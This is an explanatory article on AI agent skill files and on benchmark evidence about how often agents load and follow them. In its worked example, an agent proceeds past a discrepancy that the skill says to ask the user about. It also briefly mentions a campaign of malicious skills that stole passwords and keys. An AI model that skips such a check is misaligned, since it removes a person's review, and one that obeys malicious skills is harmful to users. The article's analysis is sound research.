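# Do AI agents do what their skill files say?

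## What is an agent skill, and what does it mean to follow one?

An agent skill is a stored, reusable procedure for one class of tasks, which an AI agent can load when a task seems to need it. The agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a file reader or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it treats the task as finished. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the text given to the model, and runs the actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of harnesses. To add a skill, someone writes instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms or deploying a website, in a text file named SKILL.md and puts it in a folder where the harness will find it. All the skills available to an agent make up its skill store.

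The instructions are in plain language, so people can read them too. But readers can predict what an agent will do from its skills only as far as the agent follows them, and its behaviour can depart from the text at several points before the task is finished.

### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard that dozens of products now share, requires SKILL.md to start with a header containing a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body below the header can contain whatever the skill's author thinks will help. The standard recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases but imposes no structure, so the steps an agent must carry out and the actions it must avoid (prohibitions) are mixed together in free-form text. The skill's folder may also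 hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

Take an invented skill that prepares an expense report. Its folder holds a script and a template besides this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: expense-report
description: Prepares a monthly expense report from a ledger.
  Use when the user asks for an expense report.
---
1. Run scripts/total_ledger.py on the ledger. The script makes a
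   temporary copy of the ledger and prints the totals.
2. Compare the totals with the bank statement.
3. If they differ by more than $50, stop and ask the user. Do not
   fill in the template before the user answers.
4. Fill in assets/template.xlsx.
5. Delete the temporary copy.
```

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 if it does not. The policy π maps the observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. The termination condition T returns 1 once the skill is finished. R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill, and consists of a name, parameters and a return value. In the expense skill, the description stands in for C, the five steps for π and the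 name for R. The format has no separate field for T.

None of these functions can be computed from the file alone. The model has to judge whether "sort out my October spending" falls under the two-sentence description, and it has to decide what counts as comparing in the one sentence of step 2. The policy that runs depends on the text, the model and the harness, but a person who opens SKILL.md sees only the text.

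### From the description to the last action

Harnesses load skills in stages, a design known as progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who build harnesses, describes the stages. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for SKILL.md files and places each skill's name and description in the model's context. This takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. The bodies stay on disk, so at this stage the model has two short sentences about expense reports but not the $50 limit, which is in the body.

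When the user makes a request, the model reads the list and judges whether a skill on it fits. Most harnesses rely on this judgment instead of a keyword matcher or other mechanical rule. In the literature, the model's decision to load a skill is called triggering. The model can fail to load a skill that applies (a missed trigger) or load one that does not (a false trigger). To load a skill, it opens the file with its ordinary file reader or calls a special tool with the skill's name, and the full body enters the conversation. Users can bypass the model's judgment by typing the skill's name as a command. A harness can also put the full text in context from the start (preloading), as Claude Code does for some of the helper agents it delegates work to.

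According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for Codex, the harness caps the list of skills at about 2% of the model's context window, shortens descriptions when there are too many to fit in full, and may leave some skills out if the store is very large.

Once the skill's body is in context, the model chooses what to do at each step. Anthropic's launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), describes this process for a PDF skill. Claude reads the main file, chooses to open a second file on form-filling because the task involves a form, and can then run a bundled script that extracts the form's fields without loading the script or the PDF into context. With the expense skill, the agent would run the ledger script to get its totals, compare them with the bank statement, either ask the user a question or fill in the template, and finally delete the temporary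 copy. The format doesn't enforce this order or guarantee the deletion. To check whether the agent followed these steps, an observer needs the trace, which is the record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and changed files.

An agent can lose a skill's instructions during a long session. According to *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, the harness inserts the skill's body once and does not re-read the file on later turns. When the conversation outgrows the context window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill in use, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in total. This can drop instructions near the end of a long file, or an entire skill that the agent loaded early in the session. The Agent Skills guide for harness builders notes that the agent then continues without the instructions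 and without any visible error.

### From Minecraft programs to a shared format

Procedural memory is a much older idea than language models; Jiang and colleagues trace it to cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar and to reinforcement learning. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs, introduced an early skill library for language-model agents. When a second GPT-4 prompt, acting as critic, judged that a program had worked, the system saved the program under an embedding (a numerical representation) of its description. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions matched most closely and added them to the prompt so that GPT-4 could build on them. Voyager reached diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. The paper describes the stored skills as interpretable, which is a fairly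 strong property for program code because once the agent runs a function, the computer executes it exactly as written.

A separate line of work gave agents the written operating procedures that companies already had for their staff. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) automated customer-care procedures for sellers on an online marketplace. The procedure stayed in plain text. At every turn, a language model used that text and a memory of what had happened so far to choose the next action, either a message to the user or a call to another program. *SOP-Bench* (2025) turned procedures written by human experts in 12 business domains into more than 2,000 test tasks, on the premise that agents struggle with long procedures. *SOPRAG* (2026) describes other work that used such documents to steer dialogue or find the causes of faults.

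Anthropic's Agent Skills combined the library and the written procedure. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported the launch on 16 October 2025. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December, and two days later Willison noted that OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists 33 products that support the format, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a portable plugin format that carries skills from one harness to another. By July 2026, Fan and Lan (2026) had collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from about 20,500 code repositories for *Skillware*.

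### The claim that skills make agents inspectable

In *Soft Forks*, an article that the technical publisher O'Reilly ran in March 2026, Han Lee argues that skills are more transparent than earlier ways of customising a chatbot, such as OpenAI's custom GPTs, which Lee calls opaque and impossible to audit. Skills are text, so people can read them, and a team can audit them by keeping them under version control and checking every change. Lee also claims that the file is enough for a reader "to understand exactly why an agent behaves a certain way." That is a claim about what causes the agent's behaviour, and no property of the file can establish it. Lee concedes that building a skill is easy and that knowing whether it works is the hard part.

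The answer matters to people who inspect skills for safety. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign they call ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major agent marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. At the launch, Anthropic advised users to install skills from trusted sources and, for any others, to read all the files in the folder first, especially code dependencies and instructions that send the agent to outside network addresses.

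Reading a skill file is a better way to catch harmful instructions than to confirm that safeguards will work. A reviewer who finds an instruction to upload the user's passwords can reject the skill without knowing how reliably agents would obey it. But the instruction to "stop and ask the user" in the expense skill protects the user only if the agent loads the file and follows it. A reviewer who approves the skill because of that instruction is predicting that the agent will do both.

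A reviewer who reads only the skill file can also misjudge the agent, because the harness adds its own instructions about how to use skills. In December 2025 Willison copied out the ones Codex gives its model for every skill. Under them, the model should read only enough of SKILL.md to follow the workflow, and should prefer running or patching bundled scripts to retyping long code. An agent could therefore stop reading before the deletion step, or alter the ledger script, and still be following the harness's instructions.

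A skill's header can include an `allowed-tools` field. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking permission during that turn. Every other tool remains callable under the user's normal settings, and removing tools requires a different field, `disallowed-tools`. Lee, however, presents `allowed-tools` as a boundary that confines the skill to the listed tools. Reading the field that way in Claude Code gets its safety meaning backwards, because a longer list means the agent asks the user for permission less often.

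### Five gaps between text and behaviour

Fan and Lan usefully break the claim down by separating the written artifact, its interpretation at run time, the resulting performance in a particular situation, and the outcome of the task. This is meant to keep people from mistaking a description of behaviour for evidence of it. Anthropic similarly tells skill authors in its documentation that seeing a skill trigger shows that Claude found it, but not whether Claude did what the author intended. There are five gaps to look for between the text of the expense skill and a finished report.

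1. The agent does not load the skill. The user writes "sort out my October spending", the model sees no match with the description, and the $50 rule never enters its context.
2. The agent loads the skill but skips or changes steps. It leaves the temporary copy on the disk, say, or applies the $50 limit to each spending category instead of the total. Compliance, the share of required steps that the agent carries out, is the usual measure here.
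3. The agent follows the skill, but the skill makes no difference. A capable model may well add up a ledger and check it against the bank statement unprompted. If so, the same report would appear with the file deleted, and the text describes the behaviour without explaining it. The $50 threshold is another matter, since a model would hardly arrive at that figure by itself.
4. The task succeeds by another route. The agent ignores the bundled script, totals the ledger with code of its own and hands over a correct report. Anyone who grades only the report will credit the skill.
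5. Another instruction or habit wins. The user has asked not to be interrupted, so the agent carries on past a $180 discrepancy. Or the model has picked up a reluctance to delete files in training (a trained disposition, meaning a habit or value it shows without instruction) and keeps the temporary copy.

One run can fall into several of these categories at once. For example, an agent that never loaded the skill may still produce a correct report by its own method. The same trace can also have more than one explanation. An agent might leave a temporary copy behind because of an oversight or a trained habit, and rewording step 5 may fix the oversight but not the habit. A skill that makes no difference is even harder to spot, because a single trace looks as if the agent followed the skill perfectly. Showing that the skill had no effect takes a second run without it. The measured rates at which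 agents load and follow their skills vary a good deal.

### Harmful deviation and sensible adaptation

Some departures from a skill's text are what its author would have wanted. Suppose the bank statement is in euros, the ledger is in dollars, and the skill has no step for this. An agent that converts the currency before comparing adds a step that serves the skill's purpose. Comparing the raw numbers would follow the text but give a meaningless result. Now suppose the totals differ by $180 and the agent, guessing that a few payments have yet to clear, fills in the template without asking. The author foresaw this case and wrote down what to do, and the agent's deviation removes the only point at which a person would have looked at the discrepancy.

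So it matters whether the author anticipated the situation and whether the step's purpose still applies after the change. Neither is always easy to tell. If a single duplicated line on the bank statement accounts for an entire $60 difference, an agent that proceeds and reports the duplicate has broken the rule, arguably without harm. It has also decided for itself when the rule applies, which the rule didn't allow.

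Improvisation can also go wrong. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), language models operated machinery from written procedures. When the procedures did not cover a situation, the models usually relied on common sense, which made them flexible but not always accurate.

Claude Code gives skill authors one way to separate strict rules from guidance that calls for judgment. Anthropic advises moving a rule that must hold every time out of the skill's text and into a hook, a command that the harness runs whenever a given event occurs, whether or not the model is following the skill. Guidance can stay in the text. If an author keeps both in the text, only the wording can show which is which. In the expense skill, "stop and ask the user" and "delete the temporary copy" are both plain imperatives in a numbered list, but an agent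 that kept the copy because the original ledger had become corrupted would have helped its user. A compliance score would count that as a missed step, just like the failure to ask about the $180.

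## How often do agents load and follow the skills they are given?

Published loading rates for strong models range from about 20% to 97%, and agents that load a skill still fail to meet a large share of its requirements. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents open popular skills without being told to. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separately scored whether agents loaded skills, followed required steps and obeyed prohibitions. Most of the models in both studies now have successors.

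### Loading a skill without an order to do so

Ying and colleagues built 677 tasks in five categories: slide decks, websites, posters, charts and data reports. For most tasks, a language model started with a real web page, document or dataset and wrote a request that could have led to it. They then collected 30 frequently downloaded skills for these tasks from public marketplaces. They tested the Claude 4.6 models in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 and two older GPT models in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 in various harnesses.

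For the loading test, the researchers put a suitable skill in the folder where each harness looks for skills and gave the agent its task without telling it to use the skill. In a random sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened SKILL.md about 48% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study, opened it about 20% of the time. When explicitly told to use the skill, agents opened the file 94% of the time on average, and they opened it earlier, at step 3.3 of the run on average instead of step 4.4.

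Opus 4.6 read skills less often than several other agents, even when told to read them. It read the skill in more than 95% of slide-deck tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model consults a skill only when it judges the skill especially helpful. Their output scores partly support this, because skills raised the average score on charts and reports by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale.

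Loading skills less often can be harmless in other settings too. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, describes a system called SkillApt that decides separately whether a skill is relevant and whether loading it is worthwhile. SkillApt loaded skills in 31.5% of cases and matched the accuracy of a keyword search that loaded one every time. But an agent that skips a skill also misses its safeguards, such as the $50 rule in the expense skill.

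Ying and colleagues examined what agents did after opening the file. For skills with explicit workflows, an AI judge divided each workflow into steps, compared them with the agent's trace, and marked each step as followed, skipped or contradicted. When the task ordered agents to use the skill, most of the missed triggers disappeared, but agents still skipped steps and sometimes contradicted them.

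### Keeping only what the skill alone could supply

Before testing any agent, Han and colleagues tried to rid SKILL-USE of steps that a model would carry out even without the skill. They started with 105,586 skills from public GitHub repositories and added some from two earlier benchmarks. One filter rejected documents with too few numbered rules, named tools and words such as MUST and NEVER. The 79 skills they kept are therefore unusually explicit about procedure.

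They also applied a masked-skill check, in which they asked whether a strong model would still do what the skill requires if the skill were hidden and the model had only the user's request and common practice to go on. They dropped requirements the model would meet anyway as generic and kept the rest as skill-exclusive. They ran the check once for each skill and again for each pairing of a task with a requirement, and AI reviewers from at least two model families had to confirm the result. One of their examples of a skill-exclusive requirement is a rule to limit requests per user instead of per network address, at the skill's own threshold. The $50 limit in the expense skill would probably be skill-exclusive too.

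This left 177 tasks in nine domains, with 4.8 skill-exclusive requirements per task on average. Each task ran in an isolated container with real files. Agents had to load the skill through progressive disclosure, and each run received three scores:

- **Trigger (g)** is 1 if the agent retrieves the right skill and 0 if it does not.
- **Compliance (C)** is the weighted share of the skill's requirements that the agent meets.
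- **Boundary (B)** is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respects.

The overall Skill-Use score combines them:

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

An agent that loads the skill, meets half of its equally weighted requirements and respects every prohibition scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. If it did the same things without loading the skill, it would score 0. The rankings barely changed when Han and colleagues varied the 0.7 weight from 0.25 to 0.75.

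A model's SU is the average of its per-run scores, which is not the same as its average trigger rate multiplied by the average of the bracket. For example, if one run loads the skill and scores 0.8, and another does not load it but would have scored 0.4 if it had, the per-run scores are 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying the averages instead gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best SU, 0.613, but its component averages give a higher score. Its trigger rate was 0.972, and in the runs that loaded the skill, compliance averaged 0.625 and boundary 0.723. These figures give 0.972 × (0.7 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.723) = 0.636. Since g is always 0 or 1, this result should match the average per-run score apart from rounding, as long as all the averages cover the same runs. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference. The averages over all runs, 0.611 for compliance and 0.718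 for boundary, would give 0.625, but they include runs that never loaded the skill, which the trigger rate already accounts for.

That gap of 0.023 is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.599. The paper also reports two different scores for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, 0.267 in the main results and 0.202 in the analysis of the weights. Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore deserve little confidence.

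### What agents did after loading the skill

The table gives the main SKILL-USE results. Compliance here covers only the runs in which the agent loaded the skill.

| Model | Trigger, Claude Code | Compliance, Claude Code | SU, Claude Code | Trigger, Codex | Compliance, Codex | SU, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.972 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.966 | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.966 | 0.606 | 0.599 | 0.836 | 0.626 | 0.535 |
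| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.940 | 0.638 | 0.597 | 0.881 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.833 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.864 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.446 | 0.590 | 0.318 | 0.684 | 0.304 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.324 | 0.638 | 0.267 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.324 | 0.588 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.571 | 0.379 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.337 | 0.576 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.529 | 0.374 |

The best compliance after loading was 0.638, which means agents left more than a third of the weighted requirements unmet. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.1 both reached this level in Claude Code, although Opus 4.8 loaded the skill in 94% of its runs and GLM-5.1 in only 32%. A model can therefore be poor at recognising that a skill applies and still follow it as well as any other model once the text is in context.

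The models rank differently in each harness, with GPT-5.5 first in Claude Code and Opus 4.8 first in Codex. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi loaded skills about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen followed them much less closely in Codex. Part of the difference could come from the turn limit, which Han and colleagues set at 120 per run in Claude Code and only 80 in Codex. Their explanation is that Claude Code counts loading a skill as a step and Codex does not, but that hardly accounts for 40 turns. Agents in Codex may have run out of turns partway through long procedures, though this is less likely for Qwen, which produced the shortest traces.

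The published averages also let us estimate compliance in runs that never loaded the skill. GLM-5.1's compliance in Claude Code was 0.455 over all runs and 0.638 in the 32.4% that loaded the skill, so the remaining runs must have averaged about 0.37. The same arithmetic gives 0.37 to 0.38 for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Agents therefore met more than a third of the supposedly skill-exclusive requirements without reading the skill. Either the masked-skill check failed to remove many requirements that models meet anyway, or the scoring was too generous. The skill itself probably contributed much less than the full 0.638. Subtracting 0.37 from 0.638 would not measure its contribution, though, because agents may have loaded skills on different kinds of task from those where they didn't.

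Averaged over all runs, every model scored higher on prohibitions than on required steps. Han and colleagues conclude that models avoid forbidden actions more reliably than they complete a procedure. But an agent can respect a prohibition it has never read by not doing the forbidden thing. In Claude Code, the runs in which those four models never opened the skill must have averaged 0.60 to 0.64 on prohibitions. Kimi scored lower after loading the skill, at 0.464.

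Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure. It was highest for skills about file processing, databases and data science, which usually name a tool, a format or a well-defined operation. It was lower for business analysis and software architecture, which involve open-ended planning. Security skills were the only category in which agents complied less with prohibitions than with steps, which is a problem for anyone who reads skills to check their safeguards.

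Compliance scores also miss cases where an agent follows a skill's guidance but misapplies it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that the agent misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, overlooked a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. For example, an agent that compared a dollar ledger with a euro bank statement would earn full credit for step 2 of the expense skill.

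### Preloading, larger stores and skills that do not apply

Preloading is an obvious remedy when agents fail to load skills. Han and colleagues tested it in Codex by running each task twice with the same model, once under progressive disclosure and once with the whole skill preloaded. Preloading raised the trigger rate, most of all for models that seldom loaded skills on their own. But on tasks where the agent triggered the skill both times, SU was nearly the same. It is unclear what triggering means for an agent that already has the full text, but the similar scores suggest that preloading does little for compliance. With the expense skill, preloading would help when a user writes "sort out my October spending", but the agent would be about as likely to skip the bank statement.

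Preloading helped most with skills that had abstract names, such as `moltbook-validator` and `tdd`. It helped little or made results worse with skills whose names contained keywords that indicated their purpose. Skill names and descriptions are among the reasons agents fail to select the right skill.

Han and colleagues ran another experiment in Claude Code with 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills installed, always including the right one. Agents loaded the right skill less often with ten skills than with one, and the drop was largest for the weaker models. The rates changed little beyond ten skills. In nearly all of the added failures, the agent loaded no skill. Agents loaded a wrong skill in no more than a few percent of runs. A store of 30 skills is small, so these results are a poor guide to stores of several hundred.

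They also wrote 53 tasks that overlapped with a skill's topic but did not need its procedure, and gave them to six models in Claude Code. The models that were best at using skills tended to load them needlessly most often. This pattern rests on only nine tasks, because all six models made the same choice on the other 44. On those nine, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each loaded the skill needlessly seven times and GLM-5.1 twice, mostly when the user wanted some kind of document on the skill's topic. GLM-5.1 also failed to load skills on two thirds of the tasks that did need them, so its low count of needless loads is not evidence of better judgment.

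### Partial use and task completion

Agents that used skills poorly also tended to get poor results. Han and colleagues paired each of 779 Claude Code runs that had loaded the skill with a run of the same model on the same task with no skills available. Agents did worse on the task with the skill than without it when SU was below about 0.5, and better when it was above that.

Han and colleagues argue that a partial procedure is worse than none, because the agent commits to the skill's tools or format without finishing the procedure. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. An agent that opens the expense template but never gets the totals may hand over a half-empty spreadsheet, when without the skill it would have written a correct summary. However, the researchers controlled only which runs had the skill, not how well the agent used it. A run that broke down halfway for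 an unrelated reason would get both a low SU and a poor task result, making the skill look harmful.

### Why loading rates differ so much

Opus 4.6 opened skills about 20% of the time in OpenSkillEval. In SKILL-USE, Opus 4.7 loaded them in 97% of Claude Code runs and Opus 4.8 in 94%. The two benchmarks tested different Claude models, so changes between versions could account for much of the difference.

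The tasks are probably part of the explanation too. In OpenSkillEval, one model in one harness, given the same instruction to use the skill, did so less than 50% of the time on charts and reports but more than 95% of the time on slide decks. A capable model can produce a chart without help, so a popular charting skill may add little. Han and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each task to fall within the scope of a particular skill and to depend on something that the skill prescribes. An agent cannot see those requirements before it loads the skill, but a specialised request probably makes it easier to notice that the skill's description matches the task.

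An explicit order in the prompt nearly doubled the average rate in OpenSkillEval. The rates in SKILL-USE were high without one, with prompts that read like ordinary user requests. Han and colleagues also used high reasoning effort for the models that offered it, while Ying and colleagues kept the harness defaults. The counting method could also affect the rates, because Claude Code can load a skill through a dedicated tool, which a count of explicit file reads might miss.

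In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents with 83 skills looked for flaws in blockchain programs. Under Codex, GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. The paper attributes this difference mainly to model capability. That conclusion is too strong, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro loaded the right skill in 65% of its Codex runs in SKILL-USE. The audit tasks or the larger set of skills could also have kept it from loading any.

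For newer models, there are only indirect measures. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a rerun of an existing benchmark, covers 36 combinations of model and harness, including ones with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. The number of skill uses it found in traces varies widely between models. GPT-5.5 referred to skill files far more often in the Codex harness than in OpenHands, yet its task scores were almost equal, at 62.6% and 62.2%. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported an average "discoverability" score of 82 out of 100 for more than 300 of its own skills, tested in Claude Code and Codex. This score is not a loading rate, because it also rewards productive tool use and leaving irrelevant skills alone. Agents with no skill installed scored 42.

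With one run per task, a study cannot distinguish a model that always loads the same half of the skills from one that loads each skill half of the time. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have registered a plan in *Skill Roulette* to tell these apart by repeating identical runs, for a total of 20,400 runs with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses. They will count both file reads and calls to a skill tool, but they have not yet reported results. The distinction matters most for jobs that need several skills. If an agent has a 60% chance of loading each of four skills, independently, it will load all four in about 13% of runs.

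### How far to trust the step scores

Han and colleagues could check mechanically whether an agent had loaded a skill, but it was harder to score whether the agent had followed the skill's steps. They used fixed rules where they could, such as searching the recorded tool calls or inspecting the output files, and had GPT-5.4 judge the rest. GPT-5.4 answered one yes-or-no question at a time and had to base each answer on the agent's actions and files, not on what the agent said it had done.

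Even so, the scores for individual runs were unstable. When the same judge scored the same 83 runs three times, the intraclass correlation was 0.60 for compliance and 0.47 for boundary. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between runs, so roughly 40% of the variation in compliance was noise from the judge. The SU of a single run typically shifted by about 0.14 between scorings. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.01 in a model's average over 177 tasks. That is small enough to separate GPT-5.5 from Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code but not from Opus 4.7. Repeated scoring cannot reveal whether a judge is consistently too lenient or favours models from its own developer.

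Han and colleagues also had five people mark a sample of 100 rubric items. Pairs of markers agreed 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures measure how well the people agreed with one another, not with GPT-5.4, and they suggest that some items have no clear answer.

The step labels in OpenSkillEval, which mark each step as followed, skipped or contradicted, have less support. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the models tested. Four researchers reviewed its scores for finished outputs and found about 6% unreasonable, but that review did not cover the step labels.

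Studies of other agents that compared AI judges directly with people have mostly found good agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of criteria across 100 traces, with a kappa of 0.89. *ClawTrack* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score single turns. Its kappa with the average of three experts was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the experts, though agreement was slightly lower on whether an agent had verified its results. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), an AI judge and a human reviewer agreed roughly 90% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers did, but they were judging software specifications rather than traces.

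*OpenSkillEval*'s labels depend on matching individual steps to a trace, and judging step by step may be less reliable than judging the whole trace. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that saw the whole trace agreed substantially with people, but one that worked step by step reached a kappa of only 0.51 to 0.61, mainly because it was more lenient. If the judges of skill use are also too lenient, agents follow even fewer steps than reported.

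Mechanical checks avoid the problem where they are possible. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured seven of its 11 kinds of coding-agent misbehaviour by comparing code or files, and used an AI judge for the other four, including whether the agent had read the files it needed. For the expense skill, a short script can confirm that the temporary copy is gone, but someone has to judge whether the agent compared the totals with the bank statement.

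## Why do agents load the wrong skill, or none?

Under progressive disclosure, an agent chooses among skills by their names and short descriptions, so differences found only in the skills' bodies can't affect the choice. According to its description, the model should use the expense skill "when the user asks for an expense report".

The decision can go wrong in three ways. The first is a missed trigger, where the agent doesn't load the skill it needs. This may happen when a user writes "sort out my October spending", because the request doesn't mention an expense report. The second is a false trigger, where the agent loads a skill it doesn't need. If a user asks who has to approve an expense report, the request closely matches the skill's description, so the agent loads the skill and starts looking for a ledger when the user wanted a one-line answer. The third is choosing the wrong skill.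 Suppose the store also contains `budget-summary`, which "summarises monthly spending from a ledger". If the agent loads it for the October request, the summary may look fine, but the agent had no instruction to compare the totals with the bank statement.

Fixing one error can cause another. If the author broadens the description to "Use for anything to do with spending", the agent will load the skill for more requests like the October one, but also for more questions about policy. The description will also overlap more with that of `budget-summary`.

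### What the model sees in Claude Code

Claude Code lists the name of every skill the model may load, usually with a description. According to Anthropic's documentation, each entry can have up to 1,536 characters, including an optional `when_to_use` field for example requests, and the whole list is limited to 1% of the model's context window. For a window of 200,000 tokens, that is about 2,000 tokens, enough for 20 to 40 skills of typical length.

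When the list of skills is too long, the harness keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with the least-used skills. A skill for an occasional job, such as a monthly expense report, would therefore be among the first to lose its description. The model would then have only the name `expense-report` to compare with a request like "sort out my October spending". It would probably load the skill even less often, which would keep the skill among the least used.

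Users can easily overlook missing descriptions. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes finding five skills listed without descriptions, and no error message. Claude Code writes a warning to its debug log, and its `/doctor` command estimates how much context the list takes up. To make room for more descriptions, users can raise the budget or list less important skills by name alone. Codex gives users less control. Vaughan reported in *The 2% Ceiling* in July 2026 that they could not change its 2% cap.

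If a formatting error keeps Claude Code from parsing a skill's header, Claude Code loads the skill without its description. The user can still call the skill by name, but the model has no description to match. Skills in a subfolder of the project don't appear until the agent reads or edits a file in that subfolder.

A user can bypass the model's judgment by typing `/expense-report` at the start of a message. If the name comes after other text, it only gives the model permission to load the skill. An author can also set `disable-model-invocation: true`, which removes the skill from the model's list so that only the user can start it. Anthropic recommends this for actions with side effects, such as deploying a website. The setting prevents false triggers, but the skill won't load if the user forgets to ask for it.

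Even a typed command can load the wrong file. According to Anthropic, when two skills have the same name, a company-wide skill overrides a personal one, and a personal one overrides the project's. An employee with an old personal copy of `expense-report` would therefore get that copy instead of the team's current version in the project. The model has made no mistake, but a colleague who reads only the project's copy would be wrong about which instructions the agent loaded.

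### Agents skip skills written for the task

Agents skip skills even when the list is short and every skill on it is useful. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies hand-written skills for each task. These skills fit their tasks unusually closely. For counting flood days at river gauges, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for the count.

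Liu and colleagues ran each task three times under each condition, using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in a harness called Terminus-2, and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code. In some conditions the agent had to search a collection of 34,198 public skills and pick five. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
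| Hand-written, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-written, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five found by search, hand-written ones in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five found by search, hand-written ones removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When Claude could decide for itself which skills to load, it loaded all the hand-written ones in 49% of runs, only some of them in about 13%, and none in 38%. Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant skills, called distractors, to bring the total to five. Claude then loaded all the hand-written skills in 31% of runs, and its pass rate fell to 43.5%.

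Some of these omissions did little harm. Loading every hand-written skill raised Claude's pass rate by 20 points over having none. When Claude chose which skills to load, it loaded the full set in only half its runs, but its pass rate still rose by 15.8 points. It may have skipped skills mostly where they mattered least, although runs that loaded only some of the skills could also have benefited. With distractors, the gain fell to 8.1 points, so the additional omissions probably included skills that Claude needed. Each pass rate comes from 252 runs, and a difference of about four points could be chance. Qwen's pass rate was slightly higher with distractors, at 33.7%, than without them.

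Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, and telling it to load them all made no difference to its results. But having the skills still raised its pass rate from 21.8% to 38.9%. Liu and colleagues take Kimi's high loading rate as a sign that the harness strongly influences loading. Their experiment can't show that, because each model ran in only one harness, so the high rate could equally come from the model.

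An agent can load skills more often and still do worse. In another experiment, each agent explored the task and then rewrote the skills it had found. When the collection included the hand-written skills, this raised Kimi's loading rate from 70% to 95% but lowered its pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%. The same procedure raised Claude's loading rate from 44% to 72% and its pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

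An agent that searches a large collection can also fail because the search doesn't return the right skill. If a search for "October spending" misses the expense skill, for example, the agent can't load it. In the best version of the search, Claude's top five results contained 65.5% of the hand-written skills on average, compared with 26.6% for keyword search alone.

### Store size and similarity

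Large stores tend to contain more skills that resemble one another, so a simple comparison of small and large stores mixes two possible causes of error: the number of skills and their similarity. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) separated them using invented skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a request and a list of one-line skill descriptions, and had to answer with one skill's identifier.

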